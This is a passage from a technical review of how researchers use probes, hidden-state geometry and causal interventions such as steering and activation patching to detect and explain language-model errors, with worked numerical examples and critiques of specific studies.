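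Right and wrong answers to the same question make the cleanest comparison because they share the same topic, wording and difficulty. Any predictor that uses only the question gives them the same score, so its within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5. The researcher doesn't need to know what made the question hard. But a difficulty score computed from the model's other attempts at the question is misleading here. If a model gets 4 of 10 attempts right, each right answer has 3 right answers among the other nine, and each wrong answer has 4. The score therefore ranks every wrong answer as more likely to be right, which gives a within-question AUROC of 0 instead of 0.5.

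Bulut applied the comparison to a reconstruction of an earlier result, in which a probe seemed to predict success after only four tokens of reasoning. The reconstruction used 256 solutions to each of 128 mathematics problems by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Across problems, the probe scored 0.849, close to the published 0.84. Within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong solutions, the same probe scored 0.496, and it stayed near chance up to 512 tokens. Rating each solution by how often the model solved the same problem in its other 255 attempts scored 0.981 across problems, without using hidden states.

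The hidden states did contain some information about the individual attempt. When Bulut subtracted each problem's mean from its hidden states, a new probe trained on the remainder reached 0.556 after 32 tokens. Most of the signal came from three problems that the model rarely failed. On two of them, failed solutions were four to six times shorter than successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning.

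Comparing answers to the same question rules out differences between questions as an explanation for a probe's scores, but the answers can still differ in length, wording and confidence. Kirin's probe read the first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic puzzles, using only answers that had not stated a conclusion by that point. It gave the right answer a better score than the wrong one in 74% of 73 held-out pairs. A language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens as text did about as well, so the visible words also contained much of the information. The same test on GSM8K was inconclusive.

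Bulut's argument also applies to Yuan and colleagues' probe, whose high AUROC came from comparing solutions across problems. Bulut notes that their within-problem analysis found differences as small as 0.13 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.54.

The comparison also excludes some of the most important errors, because it works only for questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. These were 22% to 41% of the cases in the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied. If a model answers "New Haven" in every sample, it never gives a right answer to compare with the wrong one. For constant errors like this, researchers have to use question-text and difficulty baselines instead.

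### Random labels that a probe can memorise

A probe can also score well by memorising its inputs. Hewitt and Liang devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), using ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

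| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, a strong argument for using linear probes. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. ELMo's first layer was more accurate than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Wang and colleagues still use selectivity in place of raw scores.

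*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy for the probe is therefore to memorise each word's tag, which may make the control task too easy for a fair comparison.

A control task for errors is more useful if it attaches random labels to something that recurs across questions, such as the answer. If each question gets its own random label and the test questions are all new, no probe can predict their labels, so every probe will score at chance. If every "Paris" has one random label and every "Hartford" another, a probe that does well is recognising answers, and it could use the same ability to learn which answers tend to be wrong.

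High selectivity shows only that memorisation doesn't explain the probe's score. A highly selective probe can still detect something that merely accompanies the property. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states genuinely encode the property.

### A perfect score from the wrong property

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, set up such a case deliberately. They asked whether Qwen3-14B has different hidden states for three kinds of reasoning, and took 250 questions for each from a different benchmark:

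- LogiQA 2.0 stood for deduction, which applies rules to reach a necessary conclusion.
- ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, stood for induction, which generalises from observations.
- αNLI stood for abduction, which picks the best explanation.

In one study, researchers trained a penalised logistic regression probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token from every layer, using five-fold cross-validation. At layer 32 of 40, the probe was 100% accurate.

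The probe would also have been right 100% of the time if the label had been the name of the benchmark, because each label corresponds to exactly one benchmark. The benchmarks differ in style and vocabulary, and αNLI offers two answer options while the others offer four. Sahoo and colleagues next used a regression to predict each hidden state from its source benchmark, number of options and response length, then subtracted the prediction. A new probe trained on what remained was right 33.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

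They also examined the model's behaviour by matching each written solution to descriptions of the three kinds of reasoning. The match agreed with the benchmark's intended kind in 42.5% of cases. They then pushed hidden states from one kind towards another while the model reworked questions it had got wrong. This corrected 40.0% of the answers, compared with 31.7% for pushes of the same size in random directions. With at most 15 questions and 20 random directions, the difference was not significant ($p = 0.286$).

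The drop from 100% to 33.5% is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the three kinds of reasoning differently, because the same drop would have occurred if it did. Each benchmark corresponds to one reasoning label, so subtracting what the benchmark predicts also removes the average difference between the three kinds of reasoning. This leaves a linear probe with almost nothing to use. If all the classes have the same mean, the gradient terms $(p-y)\,\tilde h$ sum to zero when the weights are zero, so training leaves the weights there. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove real signal, and leave a test that subtracts only option count and length to future work. Their intermediate figure of 33.3% accuracy from the number of options alone also looks wrong. The option count identifies every αNLI question and leaves a choice between two benchmarks for the rest,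 which should give 66.7%.

The experiment shows that the probe's perfect score is not evidence of separate reasoning modes. It doesn't show that there are no such modes, although the paper's title suggests it does. To show that, researchers would need questions of all three kinds in the same format.

Removing a correlated feature can remove real signal even when the two overlap only partly. If a model writes longer answers when it lacks the relevant fact, subtracting everything that length predicts also removes part of the signal for the missing fact. If length is left in, part of the probe's score comes from answer length. Measuring how much the hidden states add to a length baseline has the same problem as subtracting length, because everything the two share is attributed to length. No statistical adjustment can divide that shared part correctly, so it is better to report the scores with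 and without the adjustment and, where possible, to collect data in which the feature doesn't vary with the label.

A probe trained to predict errors can easily learn which benchmark a question came from instead. Qwen3-14B answered 73.2% of the LogiQA questions correctly, 93.6% of ARC and 91.2% of αNLI. Given these rates, a classifier that used only the benchmark label would predict the model's errors with an AUROC of about 0.69. A probe trained on all three benchmarks together would have to exceed that figure to show that it detects more than the benchmark.

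### Comparing hidden states with the input

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tests a related claim, that language models can report on their own hidden states. It first re-examines an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who used a model's hidden states to compute a label for each of many short sentences. They showed the model some labelled examples and asked it to label new sentences. The model succeeded, which seemed to require access to its own hidden states.

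Singh and colleagues trained linear probes on the initial token vectors (layer 0), averaged over each sentence. These probes predicted one set of labels at least as well as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 70-billion-parameter version did, so the input alone was enough to predict those labels. Another set of labels came from a probe that Ji-An and colleagues had trained to detect unethical actions. When Singh and colleagues shuffled that probe's training labels, so that it defined an arbitrary direction, the models' accuracy in predicting its output fell nearly to the majority-class rate. The models had probably been judging the ethics of the sentences, but the drop could also mean that a model has access only to directions that mean something.

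A second experiment used prompts that contradict a known fact, for example by telling the model that the capital of France is Rome. The models had to predict how strongly they believed the true answer, on a three-level scale measured from their hidden states. Llama-3-70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma-3-27B 48%. Probes that received only the layer-0 vectors of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 50% and 57%. The comparison isn't equal, because the probes learned from 450 examples and the models from 30, but the probes' accuracy shows that the labels were partly predictable from the names. Singh and colleagues say only that the published results don't require access to hidden states, and that better-designed tests might.

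The layer-0 probe is also a convenient baseline for predicting errors, because it uses vectors of the same length and the same training procedure as probes on later layers. It has to average over the question's tokens, since the layer-0 vector of a final question mark is the same for every question. Averaging discards word order, so a later layer may beat it just by representing the question better, without containing anything about whether the model can answer. A separate language model trained to predict errors from the question text makes a stricter baseline.

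### Predicting the hidden state from known features

All these probes predict a property from a hidden state. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction with what they call an encoding probe. It is a penalised linear regression that predicts the hidden state from known features of the input. They measure its error on held-out data as unexplained variance:

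$$\text{UV} = \frac{\text{sum of squared prediction errors}}{\text{total sum of squares of the hidden states}}$$

A UV of 0 means the features predict the hidden states perfectly, and a UV of 1 means they predict them no better than the average state does. To find out what one feature contributes, the researcher refits the regression without it and measures how much UV rises.

An encoding probe predicts hidden states from features, which lets it compare different features on the same scale. Ordinary probes cannot do this. For the speech model wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but these figures aren't comparable because the tasks have different numbers of classes. The encoding probe showed that speech sounds accounted for more of the hidden states than speaker identity did. In a version of the model trained to identify speakers,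 an ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds from the top layers, though they contributed almost nothing to predicting those layers' hidden states. In the text model BERT, removing either grammatical features or word meanings raised UV, so grammar accounted for part of the hidden states that the individual words did not.

The same design could test whether hidden states encode correctness. A researcher would predict the hidden states from topic, length, confidence, source dataset and correctness, then remove correctness and see whether UV rises. In Sahoo and colleagues' data, removing either the reasoning label or the benchmark would barely change UV, because the two carry nearly the same information. Removing both would raise UV sharply, showing that the data cannot separate them.

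Shen and colleagues warn that an encoding probe's results depend on which features the researcher includes, and that a feature described by more numbers can appear to contribute more. Correctness is a single yes-or-no value, so it may explain only a tiny share of the variance in a hidden state's 4,096 numbers, even if a probe can decode it well. It could still matter to the output, because later layers can respond strongly to a direction along which hidden states vary very little.

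## Measuring the geometry of right and wrong answers

A probe reduces a hidden state to one score. Researchers also measure where the hidden states for right and wrong answers lie on average, how widely they spread and how they move from layer to layer. They use these measurements to find out whether errors in different tasks look alike inside a model, and whether the arrangement of the states causes some of the errors.

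### Four directions from the same data

The direction that separates wrong answers from right ones depends on how the researcher computes it, though papers often refer to "the" direction. Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, and the average for wrong answers minus the average for right answers is (2, 1). Within each group, the first number has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated.

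The simplest choice is the difference of class means, $d = (2, 1)$, which ignores the spread. The averages are further apart on the first coordinate, but single answers vary there with a standard deviation of 2, so the groups overlap heavily. On the second coordinate the gap is only 1, but the standard deviation is 0.5. Linear discriminant analysis allows for this by multiplying the difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

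$$w = \Sigma^{-1} d = \left(\tfrac{2}{4},\ \tfrac{1}{0.25}\right) = (0.5,\ 4)$$

If both groups are Gaussian (bell-shaped), no other linear score separates them better. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{d \cdot w}{\lVert d\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert} = \frac{5}{\sqrt{5}\,\sqrt{16.25}} \approx 0.55$$

so they lie 56 degrees apart. For Gaussian groups, scoring answers along a direction $v$ gives

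$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{v \cdot d}{\sqrt{2\,v^\top \Sigma v}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. That is $\Phi(0.88) \approx 0.81$ for the mean difference and $\Phi(1.58) \approx 0.94$ for the best separating direction.

Principal component analysis (PCA), which ignores the labels, adds two more candidates if there are equal numbers of right and wrong answers:

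| Direction | Vector | Share of variance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component | (1, 0.11) | 92% | 0.77 |
| Second principal component | (−0.11, 1) | 8% | 0.84 |
| Difference of class means | (2, 1) | – | 0.81 |
| Best separating direction | (0.5, 4) | – | 0.94 |

The second component separates right and wrong answers better than the first, although it accounts for only 8% of the variance. Right and wrong answers can therefore overlap in a plot of the leading components even when the hidden states distinguish them. Shortening the vectors with PCA before training a probe can also discard the information that separates them. Keeping only the first component here would lower the best possible AUROC from 0.94 to 0.77.

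The angle between the mean difference and the best separating direction also depends on the units. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation within the groups turns the mean difference into (1, 2) and makes the spread equal in every direction, so the two directions coincide. The coordinates of real hidden states are correlated, so standardising them doesn't fully align the two directions. Logistic regression weights point along the mean difference when the penalty is very strong, and approach the best separating direction when the penalty is weak and there is plenty of Gaussian data.

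The direction that separates the training data best may not work best on other data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, compared two ways of finding a direction in LLaMA2-7b-chat, logistic regression and the difference between class means. When the training data included the test datasets, logistic regression averaged 79.1% accuracy and the mean difference 71.6%. On kinds of task absent from training, the mean difference did slightly better, with 70.5% against 69.2%, and on Mistral-7B it led by 77.1% to 72.2%. One likely reason is that logistic regression can also fit quirks of the training datasets.

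### What each measurement can hide

A difference of means depends on which two groups the researcher compares. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed two versions in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 50 multiple-choice questions. They appended the right answer to each question and took the hidden state at the last token. For one version they subtracted the state for the same question with an empty answer, and for the other they subtracted the average state for its wrong answers. They averaged each set of differences over the questions to get a direction, then used each direction to score the options on new questions and chose the option with the highest score.

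On ARC-Challenge's four-option questions, the first version picked the right answer for Gemma-2-2B only 27.6% of the time. The second reached 66.5%, compared with 44.4% for choosing the model's most probable option. The first version subtracted the empty answer, which mostly captured the presence of an answer, right or wrong. Its displacement was also more consistent across questions than the second version's, so consistency doesn't show that a direction marks the intended property.

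Angles are easy to misread in spaces with thousands of dimensions. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions have a cosine close to 0, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{3584} \approx 0.017$. A cosine of 0.3, an angle of about 73 degrees, looks nearly perpendicular but is far larger than chance would produce.

An ordinary angle also gives every dimension equal weight, even if the hidden states hardly vary along it. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes weighting by the covariance of the test data:

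$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Two probes can rank most answers alike even when their ordinary cosine is negative. For example, probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, but if the first coordinate has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, their weighted cosine is 91/109, or 0.83. In the paper's data, which had an effective dimension below 100 in a space of 8,192, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is not very surprising, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

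The length, or norm, of a hidden state is harder to interpret. Because every layer adds to the residual stream, lengths are comparable only at the same layer and at similar positions. The output layer rescales the final state, so doubling its length leaves the probabilities essentially unchanged. A few large coordinates unrelated to whether the answer is right can also dominate the length. Armstrong and colleagues avoid these problems by scaling every state to length 1, but this also discards any signal in the length.

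Dimension can refer to the states as a whole or to the signal within them. One common measure of the states' effective dimension uses the variances $\lambda_i$ along the principal components:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

In the two-coordinate example, it equals 1.17, so the data are nearly one-dimensional, but the best separating direction runs mostly along the other dimension. Counts of linear dimensions can also exceed the intrinsic dimension, the number of values needed to specify a point on the shape the states form. For example, the days-of-the-week circle occupies two linear dimensions but has an intrinsic dimension of one.

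*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measures the signal with partial least squares, which selects directions by how strongly they vary with the label. Classifiers using eight such directions reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.94 across eight models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Eight is a small fraction of the thousands of directions available, but the same eight may not work on another dataset.

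### Does one direction mark errors in every task?

If a model had a single internal sign of error, a probe trained on history questions should also detect mistakes in arithmetic. Orgad and colleagues tested this by training a probe on each of ten datasets and applying it to the other nine. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, most scores were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of a shared sign because they counted the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC. A probe that ranked answers backwards with an AUROC of 0.3 therefore scored 0.7. Even with this generous rule, the probes rarely beat a score based on the model's output logits. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts or applying common sense.

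In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) tested whether the angle between two probes helps explain how well they transfer between datasets. They trained probes on the answers of three models of up to 8 billion parameters to seven datasets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. In their main results, from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, both general-knowledge datasets, had a cosine similarity above 0.7 and transferred well between the two. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine similarity and transfer was 0.59.

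The title of that paper overstates these results. A cosine just below 0.5 corresponds to an angle of about 60 degrees, and even much smaller cosines would be well above chance in this space. A correlation of 0.59 means the angle accounts for about a third of the variation in transfer, which is too little to establish it as the cause. Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which use only some of the coordinates, and found that most pairs of probes had fewer than 15% of their coordinates in common. This adds little, because when several coordinates carry the same information, a sparse probe may pick any of them.

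Their tests on unseen tasks are stronger evidence. Probes trained on six datasets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on it directly, and no weighted sum of the six separate directions closed the gap. A more complex classifier that combined 16 small networks did no better. When Azizian and colleagues set a threshold for accepting answers on an unseen task, the rate of accepted wrong answers averaged 34% and was 69% or more in the worst fifth of cases. A stricter method lowered the average to 9% but accepted only 24% of the right answers.

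Armstrong and colleagues also report low cosines between the directions for ARC-Challenge, high-school biology and TruthfulQA. Across five models, most were below 0.17, and the highest was 0.31. They then used the ARC-Challenge direction to choose answers on other tasks. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing the option the model rates most probable.

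| Test task | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge itself | +24.3 | +20.3 | +6.3 |
| Biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| Chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| World history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA, using its own direction | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

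Armstrong and colleagues say the angles explain this pattern, but the biology result contradicts them. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the ARC-Challenge and biology directions had a cosine below 0.16, yet the ARC-Challenge direction worked almost as well on biology as on its own task. The low cosine is probably due to noise, since the biology direction was estimated from few examples and did not improve Qwen even on biology. Errors in estimating a direction pull its cosine with any other direction towards zero. A large angle may therefore mean only that one of the directions is poorly estimated, though a small angle between two well-estimated directions is still informative.

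In *The Confidence Manifold*, probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, a dataset of true and false answers paired with passages. Retraining on HaluEval raised the AUROC to 0.99, and the old and new directions had an absolute cosine similarity of 0.08. Scores unrelated to correctness would give an AUROC near 0.5, so the probe at 0.18 usually ranked false answers above true ones. This can happen even when the two directions are nearly perpendicular, because the covariance of the data can make their scores negatively correlated.

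Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence for a shared direction. They collected 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task, trained probes on 41 of them, and tested on the other eight, which belonged to three kinds of task absent from training. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA was 82.3% accurate on TruthfulQA but averaged 54.4% on the eight test datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Training on the 41 datasets raised that average to about 70%, compared with 64.8% from asking the model whether each answer was correct. The variety of training data mattered far more than the amount, since ten examples per dataset did about as well as 800.

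These results are hard to compare with those of Azizian and colleagues. Liu and colleagues trained their probe on many more datasets, but most of the wrong answers did not come from the model they were probing. They took wrong options from multiple-choice tests and had GPT-4 write false answers for other datasets, including some used for testing. A probe could therefore do well partly by detecting patterns in GPT-4's false answers. Their probe also combined the outputs of selected attention heads from several layers, so it did not test for a single direction in one hidden state.

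A probe can succeed on all the tasks it was trained on even if those tasks share no property. Azizian and colleagues found that one probe trained on all seven of their datasets did only slightly worse than seven probes trained separately, and that adding the separate probes' weights worked about as well. A sum of perpendicular directions can work on every task if the answers to each task vary little along the directions for the others. Only transfer to new kinds of task can show a shared property. Liu and colleagues' 70% on such transfer suggests a common component, but one too weak to replace a probe trained on the task at hand.

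Even within one task, the direction can change with the prompt. Poulis and colleagues found that, without instructions in the prompt, a probe trained on one arithmetic task reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on factual tasks, while a probe trained on another transferred only weakly. With an instruction to assess truth, the second probe also reached 0.96, though transfer to harder tasks still failed. For long solutions, *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) suggests that the direction depends on the kind of step, such as making a plan or recalling a fact. Researchers who want to explain an error should therefore train the probe on the task and prompt format in which the error occurred, and test transfer separately.

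### The path across layers

All these measurements use hidden states from fixed layers. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, look instead at how a state changes on its way through the model. The basic quantity is the displacement $\Delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$, the vector that one layer adds. From it they compute several simple descriptions of the path:

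- Velocity is the length of a displacement, $\lVert\Delta_\ell\rVert$.
- Acceleration is the change in velocity from one layer to the next.
- Arc length is the sum of all the velocities.
- Directional curvature is the cosine between successive displacements.

If a state moves from (0, 0) to (3, 0) and then to (3, 4), its velocities are 3 and 4 and its arc length is 7. Its directional curvature is 0 because the path turns by 90 degrees. According to the paper, higher directional curvature means sharper turns, but its formula gives sharper turns lower values, from 1 for a straight path to −1 for a complete reversal.

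None of these measures reliably indicated a right answer. On Llama-3.1-8B, velocity did best, but no measure consistently matched the accuracy of choosing the model's most probable answer. Results on Qwen2.5-14B were even less consistent. A long path could also reflect unusual words or a longer answer.

Damirchi and colleagues therefore trained an LSTM, a small network that reads a sequence step by step, on the displacements at every token and layer. They expected this to transfer better because subtracting neighbouring states removes whatever both contain, such as the identity of the word. After training on ARC-Challenge, the LSTM averaged 79.3% on eight other benchmarks, compared with 70.5% for a linear probe on the middle layer. After training on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the LSTM averaged only 53.0% and the linear probe 50.6%.

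The improvement may have little to do with displacement. The same LSTM, when given the hidden states themselves, did better after training on ARC-Challenge (83.6%), about equally well after training on the easier ARC questions, and worse after training on OpenBookQA (69.9% against 76.8%). Reading many states in order clearly helped. When the researchers gave the LSTM only one layer, its average fell to 70.4%, the same as the linear probe's, and a network that ignored the order of the displacements reached 73.2%.

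The LSTM scored 96.9% on BoolQ after training on ARC-Challenge, but only 85.1% after training on BoolQ itself. It is unusual for a classifier to do so much better when trained on a different dataset, so it would be worth checking the answer format for accidental cues.

*Truth as a Trajectory* and *Correctness Is a Direction* mainly score answers supplied by a benchmark, and the wrong ones may differ from the errors a model makes by itself. When Armstrong and colleagues used their ARC-Challenge direction to choose among five model-generated answers to each TriviaQA question, accuracy was 35.3%, slightly below the 36.0% from greedy decoding. Choosing a correct answer whenever the five included one would have given 46.7%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the result to the difference in format between short benchmark options and free-form answers.

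### When features interfere

The arrangement of hidden states might also cause errors. A feature is any property a model encodes, such as a language or a person's profession. A model probably represents far more features than its hidden states have dimensions. The features' directions therefore cannot all be perpendicular, and some must overlap, which is called superposition.

Suppose a hidden state is the sum of two feature vectors of length 1 whose cosine is $c$. Measuring the first feature with a dot product gives $1 + c$ instead of 1, because the second feature adds $c$, an error called interference. A later layer could remove it exactly by solving two equations for the two features. But if the hidden state also contains random noise, this correction multiplies the variance of each estimate by $1/(1-c^2)$, which is 1.1 for a cosine of 0.3 and 5.3 for a cosine of 0.9.

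Overlap is sometimes useful. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, distinguish incidental interference, where unrelated features share space because they rarely occur together, from structural interference, where the overlap reflects a real relationship. In their illustration, rock, paper and scissors form an equilateral triangle in a plane, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along a third axis. They measure how much of a dimension each feature vector $W_i$ has to itself by

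$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^4}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

Each corner of the triangle has a cosine of −0.5 with the other two, so $D_i = 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3$. Heads and tails have a cosine of −1 with each other, so $D_i$ is 1/2 for each. Together, the five features use three dimensions.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, used interference to predict which combinations of familiar ideas a model would get wrong. One of their tests used two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They kept only questions for which the model could answer both steps separately, so a missing fact could not explain a failure. They then took the last-token hidden state for each single-step question and calculated the angle between the two, without running the combined question. Their general measure for a set $S$ of feature vectors $a_i$ is

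$$\text{CI} = \max_{i \in S}\ \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S,\ j \neq i} \left|\cos(a_i, a_j)\right|$$

which stands for compositional interference. With two vectors it is half the absolute cosine. The absolute value means that opposite directions count as maximum interference, even where the opposition is useful, as with heads and tails.

Raw cosines did not work because hidden states cluster by prompt format and type of task. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99 if the 10 comes from a shared format, but they are perpendicular without it. Lu and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting each cluster's average from its states. Before the correction, higher interference was associated with more right answers overall but fewer within each pair of clusters. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which differences between groups reverse a trend that holds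 within them.

They scored the predictions by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly the share of top-ranked items that are failures, averaged over cut-off points. A random ranking's score equals the overall failure rate.

| Model, two-step questions | Failure rate | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 |

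Without the cluster correction, the score for Llama-3.2-3B was 0.778, slightly below the failure rate. The corrected measure ranks questions usefully but predicts single questions weakly, since its correlation with right answers was only −0.21. In OLMo and Qwen, the questions with the highest interference were not the hardest. The failure rate is also an easy baseline to beat. A stricter test would compare the angles with a baseline that uses the failure rate of each of the 26 datasets the questions came from.

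A second test, on recalling facts in ten languages, comes closer to that standard because it ranks facts within each language. Lu and colleagues measured the overlap between the hidden state for a fact in English and the directions along which text in the other language varies most. For Llama-3.2-3B, this overlap predicted failures better than the baseline in all ten languages, by 0.06 to 0.20. For Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, it beat the baseline in 19 of 20 cases. The exception was Chinese in Qwen, possibly because Qwen learned many facts directly from Chinese text.

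Lu and colleagues also trained small transformers on SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump twice", where they could control the training data. Interference predicted errors better than word frequency or co-occurrence in 11 of 13 settings. They then compared 75 models trained on identical data from different random starting points. If the angles cause a model's errors, its own angles should predict those errors better than another model's angles do. They did, but only slightly. When the researchers ranked all 75 sets of angles from worst to best at predicting each model's errors, the model's own set came 42nd on average, compared with 38th by chance.

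These experiments support interference as a possible cause but do not establish it. Two single-step questions may have similar hidden states because their subjects are alike, and that similarity could make the combined question harder for a reason other than interference. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would have to reduce the overlap between the hidden states and check whether the model then answers correctly.

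## Testing whether a hidden state caused the wrong answer

A probe can decode a property that later layers never use, so to test whether the property caused an error, researchers change the hidden state while the model runs.

Suppose the hidden state after "The capital of Connecticut is" has only two numbers, and the later layers use only the first. They produce a margin, the logit of "Hartford" minus the logit of "New", equal to that first number. When the model answers "New Haven", the state is (−3, −4) and the margin is −3. When the question is reworded and the model answers "Hartford", the state is (2, 1) and the margin is 2. If other wrong and right runs look similar, a probe can separate them using the second number alone, even though changing that number would never change an answer.

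*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested whether a language model relies on the properties that a probe can decode from its hidden states. It removed several linguistic properties from the hidden states, one at a time, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. How accurately a probe could decode a property had almost no correlation with how much removing it hurt the model's predictions, though the comparison covered only a few properties.

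### Three ways to change a hidden state

Steering adds a multiple of a direction $w$, a vector of length 1. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, write the edited state as

$$h' = h + a\,\lVert h\rVert\, w$$

where $\lVert h\rVert$ is the length of the original state, so the dose $a$ is a fraction of that length. Direction removal subtracts whatever the state already has along $w$:

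$$h' = h - (w\cdot h)\,w$$

A probe with weights $w$ then gives every state the same score. Activation patching replaces the state with one from the same layer and matching position in another run:

$$h'_{\text{wrong run}} = h_{\text{right run}}$$

The table applies all three to the wrong run in the example. The probe direction (0.8, 0.6) uses both numbers.

| Edit to the wrong run | New state | Margin | Answer |
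|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−3, −4) | −3 | New Haven |
| Steer along (0.8, 0.6), $a = 0.2$ | (−2.2, −3.4) | −2.2 | New Haven |
| Steer along (0.8, 0.6), $a = 0.8$ | (0.2, −1.6) | 0.2 | Hartford |
| Steer along (0, 1), $a = 0.8$ | (−3, 0) | −3 | New Haven |
| Remove the component along (0.8, 0.6) | (0.84, −1.12) | 0.84 | Hartford |
| Patch in the state from the right run | (2, 1) | 2 | Hartford |

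Removing one direction may not remove the property. The same removal turns the right run's state into (0.24, −0.32), which a new probe could still tell apart from (0.84, −1.12). Researchers therefore use methods that remove everything a linear probe could use, such as LEACE. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes the full test in four steps: the property must be present, removing it must hurt performance, removing an equal amount of random information must hurt less, and adding the property back must restore performance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that the test assumes a method that can remove the property without damaging anything else.

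### Sufficient and necessary causes

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that copying a state from the right run into the wrong one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore "Hartford". Copying a state from the wrong run into the right one tests whether the state it replaces was necessary for "Hartford". Steering also tests sufficiency, and removal tests necessity.

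Restoring a component in the wrong run and damaging it in the right run can give conflicting results. Suppose a late component produces "Hartford" only when it receives both the name of the state and the request for a capital, and both are faulty in the wrong run. Restoring either one alone changes nothing, but damaging either one in the right run breaks the answer. If two attention heads can each supply "Hartford" independently, restoring one is enough, and damaging one does nothing. Real models have such backups, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other components compensated for about 70% of a lost contribution. An answer may therefore have depended on a component even if it survives that component's removal. A successful patch also doesn't show that the patched component is the only cause, because other components may be equally sufficient, as Joshi and colleagues note.

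A patch transfers everything in the source state, including anything unrelated to the error. Replacing the last token's state after the final layer always produces the other run's next token, so it doesn't help explain the error. The earliest layer and position at which a patch changes the answer are more informative. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend pairs of prompts that differ in one key fact, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", because patching can only detect differences between the two runs.

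They also prefer to measure the difference between two logits, as in the Connecticut margin, instead of counting changed answers, because the difference shows partial effects. But an edit that damages the whole computation can lower the initially high logit of "New", which raises the margin without making "Hartford" any more likely. Researchers should therefore check each logit separately.

### Controls for size, dose and damage

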